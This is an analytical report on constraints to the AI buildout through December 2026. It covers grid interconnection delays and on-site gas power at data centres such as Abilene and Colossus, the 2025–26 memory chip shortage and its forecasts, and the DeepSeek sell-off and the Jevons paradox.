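Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the United States has enough energy for its data centres and that the main constraint is connecting the centres and their power plants to the grid. If so, a company could build very fast or wait for years depending on its site, which is roughly what has happened.

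### Berkeley Lab's projections

Most American forecasts of data-centre demand draw at some point on Berkeley Lab's reports, so the revisions show how much expectations have changed.

| Report | Recent use | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 70 TWh in 2014 | about 73 TWh in 2020 |
| December 2024 | 176 TWh in 2023 | 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 |
| June 2026 | 192 TWh in 2024 | 464 TWh in 2028; 649 TWh in 2030 (521 to 843) |

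In 2016 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected electricity demand from US data centres to stay almost flat, because more efficient equipment had been offsetting the growth in computing. In 2024 its researchers found that demand had tripled over the previous decade and projected that it would double or triple by 2028.

The June 2026 update raised the forecasts for later years but lowered the estimate for 2024 to the low end of the previous report's range, mainly because companies had shipped fewer AI chips in 2023 and 2024 than assumed. Smith and colleagues' figure for 2028 is still near the middle of the old range for that year. They expect that by 2030 data centres will use 11.8% of US electricity, up from 4.7% in 2024, and account for a third of the growth in demand.

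The researchers calculate these numbers by multiplying the servers that companies are expected to install by the power each draws, then adding cooling and other overheads. They deliberately ignore whether the grid can supply that much power, so the 649 TWh is an estimate of what the chips would use if all of them had power. The most important assumption is how heavily the servers are used. If servers that answer users' requests were 30% utilized instead of 20%, and drew 30% of their rated power when idle instead of 20%, the 2030 total would rise by a fifth, to 782 TWh. The International Energy Agency used a similar method in early 2025 and got about 430 TWh.

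### The queue, the equipment and the workers

Before a new power plant can connect, the grid operator studies how it would change the flow of electricity and whether the network needs upgrades. Operators generally take applications in the order they arrive. Gillett reports that the median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

*The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 2,600 GW of power plants and storage projects are now in this interconnection queue, more than twice the capacity already installed. The figure counts supply that developers would like to build, though it is often quoted as a measure of unmet demand, and many of the projects will never be built. The median wait from application to operation is more informative. It is about five years, so a plant whose owner applied in late 2026 would typically start up around the end of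 2031.

Data centres apply separately to connect to the grid, as customers. In Northern Virginia their wait grew from two years to as much as seven between 2022 and 2024, and Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The lists of applicants also include speculative projects. The Chinese news agency Xinhua cites a directory of US data centres in which more than 3,000 operating sites use 49 GW. Projects under construction would need another 70 GW and planned ones 276 GW.

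An approved connection still requires equipment. By 2024, Musk and others had begun to warn of a shortage of transformers, which raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it again before it reaches a building (Fortune, 2024). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that year that buyers waited about 120 weeks for a transformer on average, up from 50 weeks in 2021. Large gas turbines are also scarce. Combined-cycle plants, the most efficient gas plants for continuous supply, have long lead times, and Cleanview describes them as largely unavailable.

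There may also be too few workers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States needs over 140,000 more skilled tradespeople by 2030 and that the existing workforce can build only 10 to 20 GW of gas plants a year, according to Li's Chinese article for Wallstreetcn.

### The forecasts of 2026

In October 2026 the investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast that US data centres would need 97 GW of power by 2028 and would be 70 GW short before building their own supply, according to Xinhua. Li reports the bank's estimates that gas turbines and engines at the sites would add about 19 GW and fuel cells about 6 GW, with some more from nuclear plants and converted cryptocurrency mines. That would leave a gap of about 32 GW, or 34% of what developers need.

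The forecast shortfall depends heavily on the estimate of demand. In the central case of Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab, data centres use 272 TWh more in 2028 than in 2024, an average of 31 GW. At 50% utilization, they would need 62 GW of new capacity. Morgan Stanley's 97 GW seems to cover new demand over a similar period. If so, it is 35 GW higher, which is slightly more than the forecast shortfall.

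In November the bank estimated that the shortage might delay the opening of about 5 GW of capacity by a year, to 2029, and that the big cloud companies would largely keep to their spending plans, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). This prediction is much milder than a 32 GW shortfall suggests.

Goldman Sachs, another investment bank, described power as "probably the forever bottleneck" in a report that Mills covered. This forecast has no date, so nobody can score it. Goldman also projected in the report that data centres' demand for power worldwide would grow by 170% between 2025 and 2030. That is about 22% a year, the same rate as in Smith and colleagues' central case for the United States.

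The insurance broker Howden compared growth rates. Since 2000, power to data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year and US grid capacity by 2%, Arshad (2026) reports in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*. The comparison sounds more alarming than it is, because data centres still took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. If both rates continued until 2030, their share would be

5% × (1.19/1.02)^5 ≈ 11%.

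Howden also calculated that data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power from outside the grid by 2030, but only if their share of the grid stayed at 5%. The firm thought this unlikely.

Some press coverage was wrong. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reported that demand from data centres was ten times the available capacity and could bring the AI boom to "a grinding halt by 2030". TechRadar appears to have misread Howden's tenfold ratio of growth rates as a ratio of quantities.

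All three firms do business connected with the shortage. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs arrange finance for companies that build data centres and power plants, and Howden sells insurance against construction risks. Morgan Stanley also said that a shortfall of 77 GW by 2029 would account for most of a $240 billion market for on-site power equipment, according to the Chinese finance site JRJ (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Goldman's fund-management arm, which oversees more than $625 billion, told investors that the physical bottlenecks were in power generation, grid equipment and cooling. The arm wrote in its own paper that AI agents use 60 to 130 times as much energy as chatbots.

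Chip companies also have a stake in these forecasts. Li reports that the heads of Nvidia and Broadcom have said that power is harder to arrange than chips or memory. A power shortage would favor Nvidia in particular, because its chips produce more output per gigawatt than most rivals' chips. TSMC, which was short of wafers, had said in January that its customers had arranged their power supplies.

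Grid operators have less commercial interest in these forecasts, but they are blamed for blackouts, so they have reason to be cautious. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, forecast that peak demand would rise by 24%, and its president spoke of a "five-alarm fire", according to headlines in Utility Dive's *Reliability*. NERC then identified no high-risk regions for the summer of 2026, which analysts called a reprieve. *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's grid operator warned in November of a shortfall of about 225 megawatts in 2033 and 1,850 megawatts by 2036. The 2033 shortfall is less than 1% of the state's peak demand.

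### Abilene

OpenAI's largest site is an example of how developers got around the wait for grid power. Workers began clearing land for the campus outside Abilene, Texas, in June 2024. It became the first part of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre program that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. The whole campus is expected to draw about 1.2 GW at its peak.

The developer, Crusoe, ordered ten gas turbines in December 2024, as the first building shell was finished. Cleanview lists plans for up to 29 turbines of this type, totalling about 1,000 megawatts, and another 180 megawatts from a second supplier. The turbines are small and arrive mostly assembled. They could power training at first, because a training run tolerates interruptions better than a service with users waiting. Once the grid connection was complete, they could become backup.

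Computing capacity at the site doubled about every five months after the first chips started running. It had the equivalent of about 130,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2025, 250,000 in December, 510,000 in May 2026 and just over a million by November. By then it had 824 megawatts for computing hardware, 29 months after land clearing began, which is about half the median wait for a new power plant to connect to the grid.

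Part of this speed came from light regulation. Texas let data centres install gas turbines under a permit commonly used by dry cleaners, with no public notice or environmental review, according to *This permit, common for dry cleaners* (Simon, 2026). The investigation, for the news site Floodlight, used thermal images from March to show turbines running at Abilene. Omaira Garcia, a neighbour, learned about the project from dust clouds that reached her ranch.

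Thomas (2026) reports in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* that Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centres for two months in the autumn of 2026, then resumed in November and approved about 5 GW within a week. One permit allows 620 gas engines at another Stargate campus, in Shackelford County. Data centres in Texas now have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas, more than the 19 GW that Morgan Stanley expected nationwide by 2028. However, permits don't guarantee that the plants will be built, and governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to pause data-centre permits.

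OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene, but work on the expansion continued. Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the expansion's owner and user, and expects the first chips there in September 2027. A project can therefore count as cancelled for one company without reducing total capacity.

### The Colossus sites

xAI built its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, even faster. It moved into an empty factory in 2024 and had 100,000 H100s there by September. The local utility could not supply enough power in time, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers.

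In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local groups, published aerial images showing 35 gas turbines at xAI's site. None of the turbines had an air permit. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and the mostly Black neighbourhoods nearby already had poor air quality. xAI and the county health department treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without a permit. The civil rights organization NAACP said in June that it intended to sue. In July the department issued a permit for 15 turbines.

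For Colossus 2, a larger site in Memphis, xAI put the gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which reconstructs the project from satellite images and company filings, suggests that xAI may have done so to get approval sooner.

| Date | What Epoch AI found | Power for computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing begins | none |
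| September 2025 | Batteries connected, turbines in place in Mississippi | none yet |
| October 2025 | First group of chips running | 239 megawatts |
| April 2026 | Second group running, more cooling | 490 megawatts |
| June 2026 | Third group running | 946 megawatts |

Turbines were hard to get by then, and xAI also used generators converted from old aircraft engines. It has installed eight of them in Mississippi, according to a New York Times report cited by Xinhua. An analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy told Xinhua that developers want power quickly and don't mind the cost or the inefficiency.

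Data centre developers' indifference to the cost of power makes sense. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that each quarter of delay at a 1 GW data centre costs about $10 billion in revenue. A site of that size uses at most 2.2 million megawatt-hours in a quarter. Even if on-site power cost $50 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, the extra bill would be about $110 million, roughly 1% of Huang's figure. Huang sells the chips and may exaggerate, but even if the lost revenue were a tenth of his estimate, there would still be a strong case for paying more for power to avoid the delay.

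After a few companies showed that this worked, others copied them. Developers now plan to generate power on site at about a third of planned US data centres, according to a Cleanview study cited in E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Most of these sites would burn gas. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, estimates that carbon dioxide emissions linked to data-centre growth could exceed 460 million tonnes a year by 2030.

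### Using less power for a few hours

Data centres could also connect sooner if they agreed to use less power when the grid is under strain. Utilities build enough plants and lines for the hour of highest demand each year, so much of that capacity is idle the rest of the time. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated how much new demand 22 large US grid areas could add without exceeding their existing seasonal peaks. These areas account for about 95% of the country's peak demand.

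The researchers took several years of hourly electricity demand and added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total exceeded the old peak, they assumed the new customers would cut their use by the excess. They raised the new load until these cuts added up to a chosen share of the energy that load would otherwise use in a year.

| Share of yearly energy given up | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
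|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Giving up 0.25% of a year's energy is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours. The cuts are spread over 85 hours because most of them are partial. In nearly 90% of those hours, the new customers could keep at least half their load running. The 76 GW is slightly more than the shortfall Morgan Stanley forecast for 2028 before counting on-site power.

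However, the study measures spare capacity across whole regions and leaves out the limits of individual power lines. A data centre in Northern Virginia gets no benefit from spare capacity that the local network cannot deliver. Operators also have to be willing to reduce the power they draw from the grid. A company can pause a training run or start its backup generators, but customers would notice if a chatbot stopped answering on the hottest afternoons of the year.

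Regulators have begun to adopt the idea. Sonal Patel's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (2026) reports that PJM is writing rules for cutting supply to data centres during shortages and that it plans to buy extra capacity. Federal regulators have approved a service in the central United States for large customers who accept interruptions, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

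Uncoordinated cuts can be dangerous, though. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia caused about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load to switch to backup power almost at once, leaving the grid with a sudden surplus. NERC has since ordered action on such losses. In November 2026, NERC and PJM each sent federal regulators proposals on large computing loads, which Sonal Patel covered in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

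### Delays and cancellations by December 2026

In early November 2026 Colossus 2 and Abilene ranked just behind New Carlisle in power for computing hardware. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 megawatts. The biggest data centres that Zuckerberg described in 2024 could have supplied about an eighth as much power to their hardware.

These sites were each at most about four months late. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of total power, including cooling, in February 2026 and Abilene to do so in July. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling, Colossus 2 passed 1 GW between April and June, and Abilene did so by the start of November.

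Goldman counted 86 projects that developers had cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October, and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. Those 86 would be about 5% of the almost 1,600 US projects that Xinhua's directory lists as under construction or planned, though the two lists may not count projects in the same way. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50% to 60% of projects to miss the one- to two-year schedules that developers are counting on.

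Few of the older forecasts mentioned local opposition. In the November elections, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A national survey that summer found that 61% of adults opposed new ones in their area. Lordstown, Ohio, which has a Stargate site, has banned future data centres. Rising electricity bills are one reason for the opposition. Researchers at Cornell University estimated that data centres paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth in four grid regions in 2025, and that data centres raised wholesale prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area.

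Developers who build private power plants can still face this opposition. Regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a large data centre, and in September the cloud company Oracle warned the developer that it would delay payments if the site was not running on time in 2028. Grid connections can also be delayed late in a project. Oracle's 1.3 GW site in Wisconsin may not get full power until October 2028 or the following spring, because the approval process for its transmission line had to start again.

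China has plentiful electricity but is short of advanced chips because of American export controls. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, yet Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The Horinger data centre has 170 megawatts of power, 18% as much as Colossus 2 had in June, so Huawei's chips need about two and a half times as much power for the same computing capacity. More power can make up for less efficient chips, but only if there are enough chips.

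Most of the 2026 forecasts are about the total power supply for all US data centres, not how large one training run can get. Even if the country were 32 GW short in 2028, a company would need only 1 or 2 GW at one site to train a model several times larger than any known in 2025. The richest developers can pay for on-site power and choose the best locations, so a shortage would probably first affect smaller companies and the running of finished models. It would affect the largest training runs later, when a single run needs several gigawatts, as Epoch AI projects for 2030.

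## The memory chip shortage of 2025 and 2026

By December 2026, a shortage of memory chips had been raising prices for more than a year, while a national shortage of electricity was still a forecast. In October 2025, large buyers paid $8.70 for a common 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM (the working memory of computers and phones). In September 2026, they paid $48, according to *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026). A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight of these chips, so their cost rose from about $70 to $384.

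### From glut to shortage

Less than three years earlier, the industry had far more memory than it could sell. In the first quarter of 2023 it held 31 weeks of stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, cut production and investment. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* notes that a new chip factory takes at least two years to build and equip, so any factory the makers put off in 2023 was not ready in 2025. Meanwhile they moved wafers from ordinary DRAM to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI chips.

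Buyers still had more bargaining power than sellers in the spring of 2025. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding* reports that when Nvidia opened talks in May about HBM for 2026, early prices were well below those of 2025. Bargaining power shifted toward sellers in the third quarter, as cloud companies installed more AI servers than expected and began to stock up on ordinary server memory for 2026 and 2027. As late as October, TrendForce (2025) expected DDR5 prices to rise through 2026 but HBM prices to fall.

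On 1 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung and SK Hynix planned to scale up production for its Stargate data centres, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". According to DIGITIMES, press reports compared this with the 2.25 million wafers a month that TechInsights expected the whole industry to produce in 2025, and concluded that one customer could take 40% of the world's DRAM.

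That percentage compares a future target with present output. The companies had signed letters of intent, and a South Korean presidential adviser said that OpenAI wanted the wafers in 2029, according to Contrary Research. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of how much memory OpenAI was using in 2026. Samsung and SK Hynix could together make about 1.3 million wafers a month in February 2026, so OpenAI's target would have taken 69% of their capacity. The announcement probably raised prices, because it gave other buyers a new reason to secure their own supply.

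### Why HBM takes more silicon

An HBM stack usually has 8 or 12 DRAM dies on top of a base die, with thousands of vertical wires running through them. The wires and the extra circuits for moving data take up space on each die, leaving less room for storage. Stacking also wastes good silicon, since one faulty layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 98% chance of surviving assembly, only 78% of stacks work (0.98^12).

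Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E, the generation of HBM then entering production, needed about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits. If a maker using 100 wafers for ordinary DRAM moves 10 of them to HBM, its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 10%. Those 10 wafers yield as many bits of HBM as about 3.3 wafers of ordinary DRAM, so the maker's total output in bits falls by about 6.7%.

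Output per wafer normally rises each year as makers fit more bits on a die. If it rises by 15%, the 90 remaining wafers produce 3.5% more ordinary DRAM than the original 100 did. Buyers who planned for 15% more still get 10% less than they planned for.

A small shortfall in memory can raise prices sharply, because a server cannot run without memory and a cloud company would rather pay several times the usual price than leave an expensive machine idle. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) put the gap between DRAM supply and demand in 2026 at only 1% to 2%.

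### Causes other than HBM

The transfer of wafers to HBM explains only part of the shortage. Flash memory, which stores files when the power is off, contains no DRAM, yet its price also rose sharply. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (May 2026) forecast that flash revenue would grow by 281% that year and DRAM revenue by 303%. HBM may have taken investment and factory space that would otherwise have gone to flash, but AI companies also wanted much more storage.

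TrendForce attributes much of the new demand to AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. A language model keeps intermediate results for every token it processes in a KV cache, so that it does not have to compute them again. For a model built like the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token, so one task of 100,000 tokens needs 33 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, which also has to hold model parameters. Servers can move part of the cache to ordinary DRAM. Agents also need more general-purpose processors to coordinate their work, and those processors use DRAM.

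By 2026 this demand had removed the makers' main reason for preferring HBM. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E sold for more than four times as much per bit as DDR5. It needed three times the wafer area, so it brought in at least a third more revenue per wafer. A year later the two sold at nearly the same price per bit, although HBM cost about three times as much to make, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). Makers had fixed many HBM prices in advance, and some kinds of DDR5 now earned more per wafer than HBM, as Zafar reports in *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*.

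IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) argues that memory makers, having learned from earlier collapses, also limited supply themselves, letting prices rise instead of using all their wafer capacity. TechInsights expects the three largest makers to collect about $300 billion in free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, roughly 65% more than in the entire previous decade.

### What AI companies paid

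Memory was already the most expensive part of an AI chip before most of these price rises. Epoch AI estimates that the share of component costs spent on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% (48–56%) in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% (60–67%) in the fourth quarter of 2025. The ranges reflect only uncertainty in the cost of memory. Total spending on components for the four largest designers' chips grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

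Companies that sell AI chips can bear these costs more easily than companies that sell phones. If components make up a quarter of an AI chip's selling price, doubling the price of HBM adds only about 16% of the selling price to the cost of supplying the chip. DRAM can make up 30% of the input costs of a phone or laptop, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, and most device makers have much thinner margins.

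CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that data centres were on course to use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. Other estimates are as low as 50%. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* estimated that DRAM and flash would account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

TrendForce also expected total capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027. Together with the second figure, this implies that spending on everything except memory, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by 9%. For every $100 the companies spent in 2026, $53 went on things other than memory. In 2027 they would spend $150, of which only $48 would go on those things.

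It is hard to know how seriously to take TrendForce's forecast of total memory revenue in 2027, because it nearly doubled within the year. The forecast was $843 billion before May 2026 and $1.28 trillion in May. In November the firm cut its forecasts for DRAM and flash, but the new figures still add up to $1.57 trillion, according to ITHome's Chinese report on TrendForce's revised forecast (2026).

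### Who went short

Phone and computer makers lost the most supply. In November 2025, IDC expected smartphone shipments to fall by 0.9% in 2026, but by the following autumn it expected a fall of 16.7%. Herbst writes that Apple raised the starting prices of its iPhone 18 Pro models by $100 and then reportedly cut its component orders. Dell had expected to charge 15% to 20% more for its computers. Other companies kept their prices the same but put less memory in each machine, which is an effective price increase that price comparisons can easily miss.

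According to CSIS, carmakers were especially vulnerable because they take a long time to approve replacement parts. The telecoms company Ericsson reported higher costs for its base stations. In June 2026 a group of American trade associations, including those for medical devices and retail, asked the government to address the shortage.

Even companies with contracts could not always get their memory. Team Group, a Taiwanese company that sells memory modules, received less than it had contracted for and had to pay 30% to 50% more on the open market. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported in October that industry sources expected the leading makers' supply to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two or three quarters. The makers' total output was not falling that fast, so the figure presumably refers to the supply left for buyers without priority.

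The largest AI companies could outbid these customers. CSIS writes that high prices were "not a binding constraint" for them but would reduce universities' and smaller companies' access to computing. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) reports that some Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for server memory in late 2026, and that North American ones took most of what became available.

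There is less evidence on whether the shortage limited the output of AI chips. AI chip designers were already buying nearly all of the world's HBM in 2025, so they could get more only if memory makers switched more wafers to HBM. Those makers reported that their HBM was sold out, which suggests that designers would have built more chips if they could have bought more HBM.

Yet their supply still grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips, the rate at which their HBM can deliver data, rose 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, faster than the chips' computing power. And because TSMC was short of processor wafers in 2026, more HBM might not have led to many more finished chips. Memory probably kept AI chip output below demand, but these figures cannot show by how much.

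### How long forecasters expect the shortage to last

The longest forecasts come from companies that sell memory. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, gave his on the day the company listed on the Nasdaq (Roach, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, 2026). Samsung issued its forecast while moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts (Joseph Chen, *Samsung*, 2026). Customers are more likely to sign such contracts if they expect years of shortage. Team Group made its forecast just after announcing record quarterly revenue and a gross margin of 49.3%, up from 42.8% three months earlier.

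Buyers, in contrast, gain from forecasts of relief because they can hold out for better terms. The forecasters who expect prices to fall are mostly consultancies and banks, whose interests are harder to identify. Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, expects the earliest relief, according to Chiang's *Sigmaintell* (2026). Counterpoint, a research firm, presented its view at a conference, according to Hwang Se-woong's Korean report for iNews24 (2026). Goldman Sachs cut its price targets for Samsung and SK Hynix shares but still advised clients to buy them, according to Kim Da-un's Korean report for iNews24 (2026). The table also includes GF Securities, a Chinese broker whose forecast appears in TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. The last forecaster is Kyung-Hyeon Kye, a former head of Samsung's chip business, whom Outlook Respawn's *Chinese DRAM Expansion Could Lower Memory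 Prices by 2027* (2026) cites.

| Forecaster | Reported in 2026 | Expected course |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | July | 2027 the worst year, shortage until 2030 |
| Samsung | July | Worse in 2027 than in 2026, lasting through 2028 |
| Micron | November | 2027 and 2028 both tighter than 2026 |
| Team Group | November | No balance before the second half of 2028 |
| TrendForce | November | DRAM prices flat in late 2027, first fall in early 2028 |
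| Goldman Sachs | November | DRAM shortfall of 5.1% in 2027 and 1.2% in 2028 |
| Counterpoint | October | Prices stable through 2027, down 20–30% in 2028 |
| GF Securities | December | Prices halve in 2028 |
| Kye | May | Relief by late 2027, possible oversupply by 2028 |
| Sigmaintell | September | Gap narrows significantly in 2027, possible downturn in 2029 |

Some of these forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Goldman expects DRAM prices to fall by 19% in 2028 even though supply will still be slightly short of demand, so falling prices don't have to mean a glut. Counterpoint describes its forecast as a return to normal, with memory shifting from servers back to phones and cars. But in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, Wang (2026) reports that investors were beginning to worry about real oversupply. The forecasts disagree most clearly about 2027,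 when Sigmaintell expects the shortage to ease and the three big makers expect it to be worse than in 2026.

Hardly any of the forecasts include probabilities. FutureSearch, which publishes probability forecasts, gave about a 25% chance that contract prices for memory would first fall by July 2027.

### The record of earlier cycles

Memory has gone through repeated booms and slumps. High prices lead makers to build factories, which open together a few years later. The DRAM boom that began in 2016 lasted about two years, and industry revenue then fell by more than a third in 2019. Another boom during the pandemic ended in the glut of 2023. Herbst writes that Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, has warned that memory booms have always ended once the new supply arrived. A boom that began in the third quarter of 2025 and lasted two years would end in the second half of 2027. If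 SK Hynix's forecast is right, this boom will last more than twice that long.

Forecasts of quick relief, however, have fared badly. IDC says many in the industry expected the shortage to ease somewhat at the start of 2026, because new capacity was opening and consumers were buying less, but prices rose faster instead.

IDC argues that this shortage is structural because each new use of AI adds demand that does not disappear between seasons. TechInsights makes a narrower claim in *The Chip Insider® AI semiconductors HBM Memory market*, that memory still goes through cycles, but milder ones, because most HBM is not a commodity that buyers can get from any maker. That is reasonable for HBM, but the sharpest price rises of 2026 were in DDR5, which is a commodity, so they could reverse as in earlier cycles.

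### New factories, contracts and substitutes

A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to CSIS. Several should open in 2027, but TrendForce doesn't expect them to increase output substantially until 2028. Samsung plans to open an HBM plant in Onyang, South Korea, in June 2028. Zhang Tiantian (2026) writes in a Chinese report for Yicai that SK Hynix has moved the completion of its four-factory site at Yongin from 2045 to 2033 and is spending about 54 trillion won on one new factory there and another in Cheongju. Many of these factories will open at about the same time, as in earlier booms.

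The makers hope that long contracts will protect them this time. Micron has signed 26 agreements that include $32 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments, and had sold 75% of its 2027 output by November. These contracts determine who gets the memory and who bears the risk of a price fall, but they add to supply only if they lead a maker to build more capacity.

Customers may also default on their contracts if prices collapse. Goldman calculated that prices would have to fall 32% to 54% below its forecast before defaulting made financial sense. GF Securities expects prices to halve in 2028. If both forecasts start from the same 2027 level, that would put prices about 38% below Goldman's forecast for 2028, which would give some customers a reason to default.

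Chinese suppliers are the biggest change from earlier cycles. Goldman expects CXMT, the fourth-largest DRAM maker, to increase its output about 2.7-fold over three years, with growth of 48% in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028. It should start to sell older types of HBM in 2027 and have 6% of the HBM market in 2028. Apple has asked the US government to allow limited use of Chinese memory, but CXMT is on a Pentagon list of companies with links to China's military. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron oppose opening the market to Chinese makers. CXMT could still relieve the shortage elsewhere by supplying Chinese phone and computer makers, which would then need less from those three.

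Designers can also use less HBM. Cerebras and Groq build chips that keep data in fast memory on the processor, although this holds far less per chip. TrendForce expects AI servers to make more use of fast flash memory, including high-bandwidth flash, because HBM is too expensive to use for everything. Flash is slower than DRAM, so it suits data that a model needs only occasionally. Some replacements just shift the shortage to other memory, since a server that keeps its KV cache in DDR5 instead of HBM competes with laptops for the same chips.

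### The state of the market in December 2026

DRAM prices were still rising, but more slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that in mid-November TrendForce forecast that prices would rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, with increases shrinking to between 0% and 5% a quarter in the second half of 2027. Flash could get cheaper as early as the first quarter of 2027. When Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for flash drives, American companies did not make up the difference, although they had done so with DRAM.

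Demand in 2028 is the largest unknown. Buyers had begun to review their plans by late November because US policy might slow the building of data centres and Nvidia might change how it finances smaller cloud companies, according to a Chinese report by Yicai (2026) on TrendForce's outlook. Counterpoint estimates that the big technology companies were already putting more than 80% of their operating cash into capital spending, and thinks growth in that spending could fall to nearly zero in 2028. Buyers have also reportedly hoarded memory, so they could stop ordering for a while even if they use as much as before. In TrendForce's weaker scenario, buyers run down their stocks and DRAM prices start to fall in the last quarter of 2027.

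The division of wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM is also unsettled. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation, to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. DDR5 cost $3 per gigabit in September 2026, at the contract price Team Group cited. If HBM4 still needs three times as much wafer area per gigabit as DDR5, it would have to sell for $9 to match DDR5's revenue per wafer. GF Securities expects DRAM modules to peak at a lower price, equivalent to $2 per gigabit, at which HBM4 would need to sell for $6. At either price, a maker free to choose would earn more revenue by moving wafers back to DDR5, which would relieve computer makers and leave AI chip designers with less HBM.

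## Efficiency gains, DeepSeek and the Jevons paradox

Nvidia lost $592.7 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a one-day record, as its shares fell by almost 17%, according to Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek had launched a free assistant the week before, and it had already overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. DeepSeek had reported training the model behind it for less than $6 million, and investors feared that if good models were that cheap to train, developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips than expected.

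Satya Nadella of Microsoft disagreed. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he posted that day, predicting that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. The Jevons paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently raises its total use. Fortune (2025) reported that analysts at Bank of America took a similar view. A few weeks later, Epoch AI argued that better algorithms would increase spending on compute, even as a share of GDP.

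Spending did increase, and Epoch AI estimated that AI companies' capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026. AI chip sales and OpenAI's computing capacity kept growing quickly. DeepSeek itself trained its next major model, V4, on more than twice as many tokens. Investors who expected demand for chips to shrink were wrong. It is harder to say whether Nadella was right, because his claim was about why demand would grow.

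### What DeepSeek's figure covered

DeepSeek had published the figure a month before the sell-off, in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. That total includes post-training but, as DeepSeek stated, excludes earlier research and trial runs. It is also far less than the price of the hardware, since it comes to about $2,700 for each of the 2,048 chips in the cluster.

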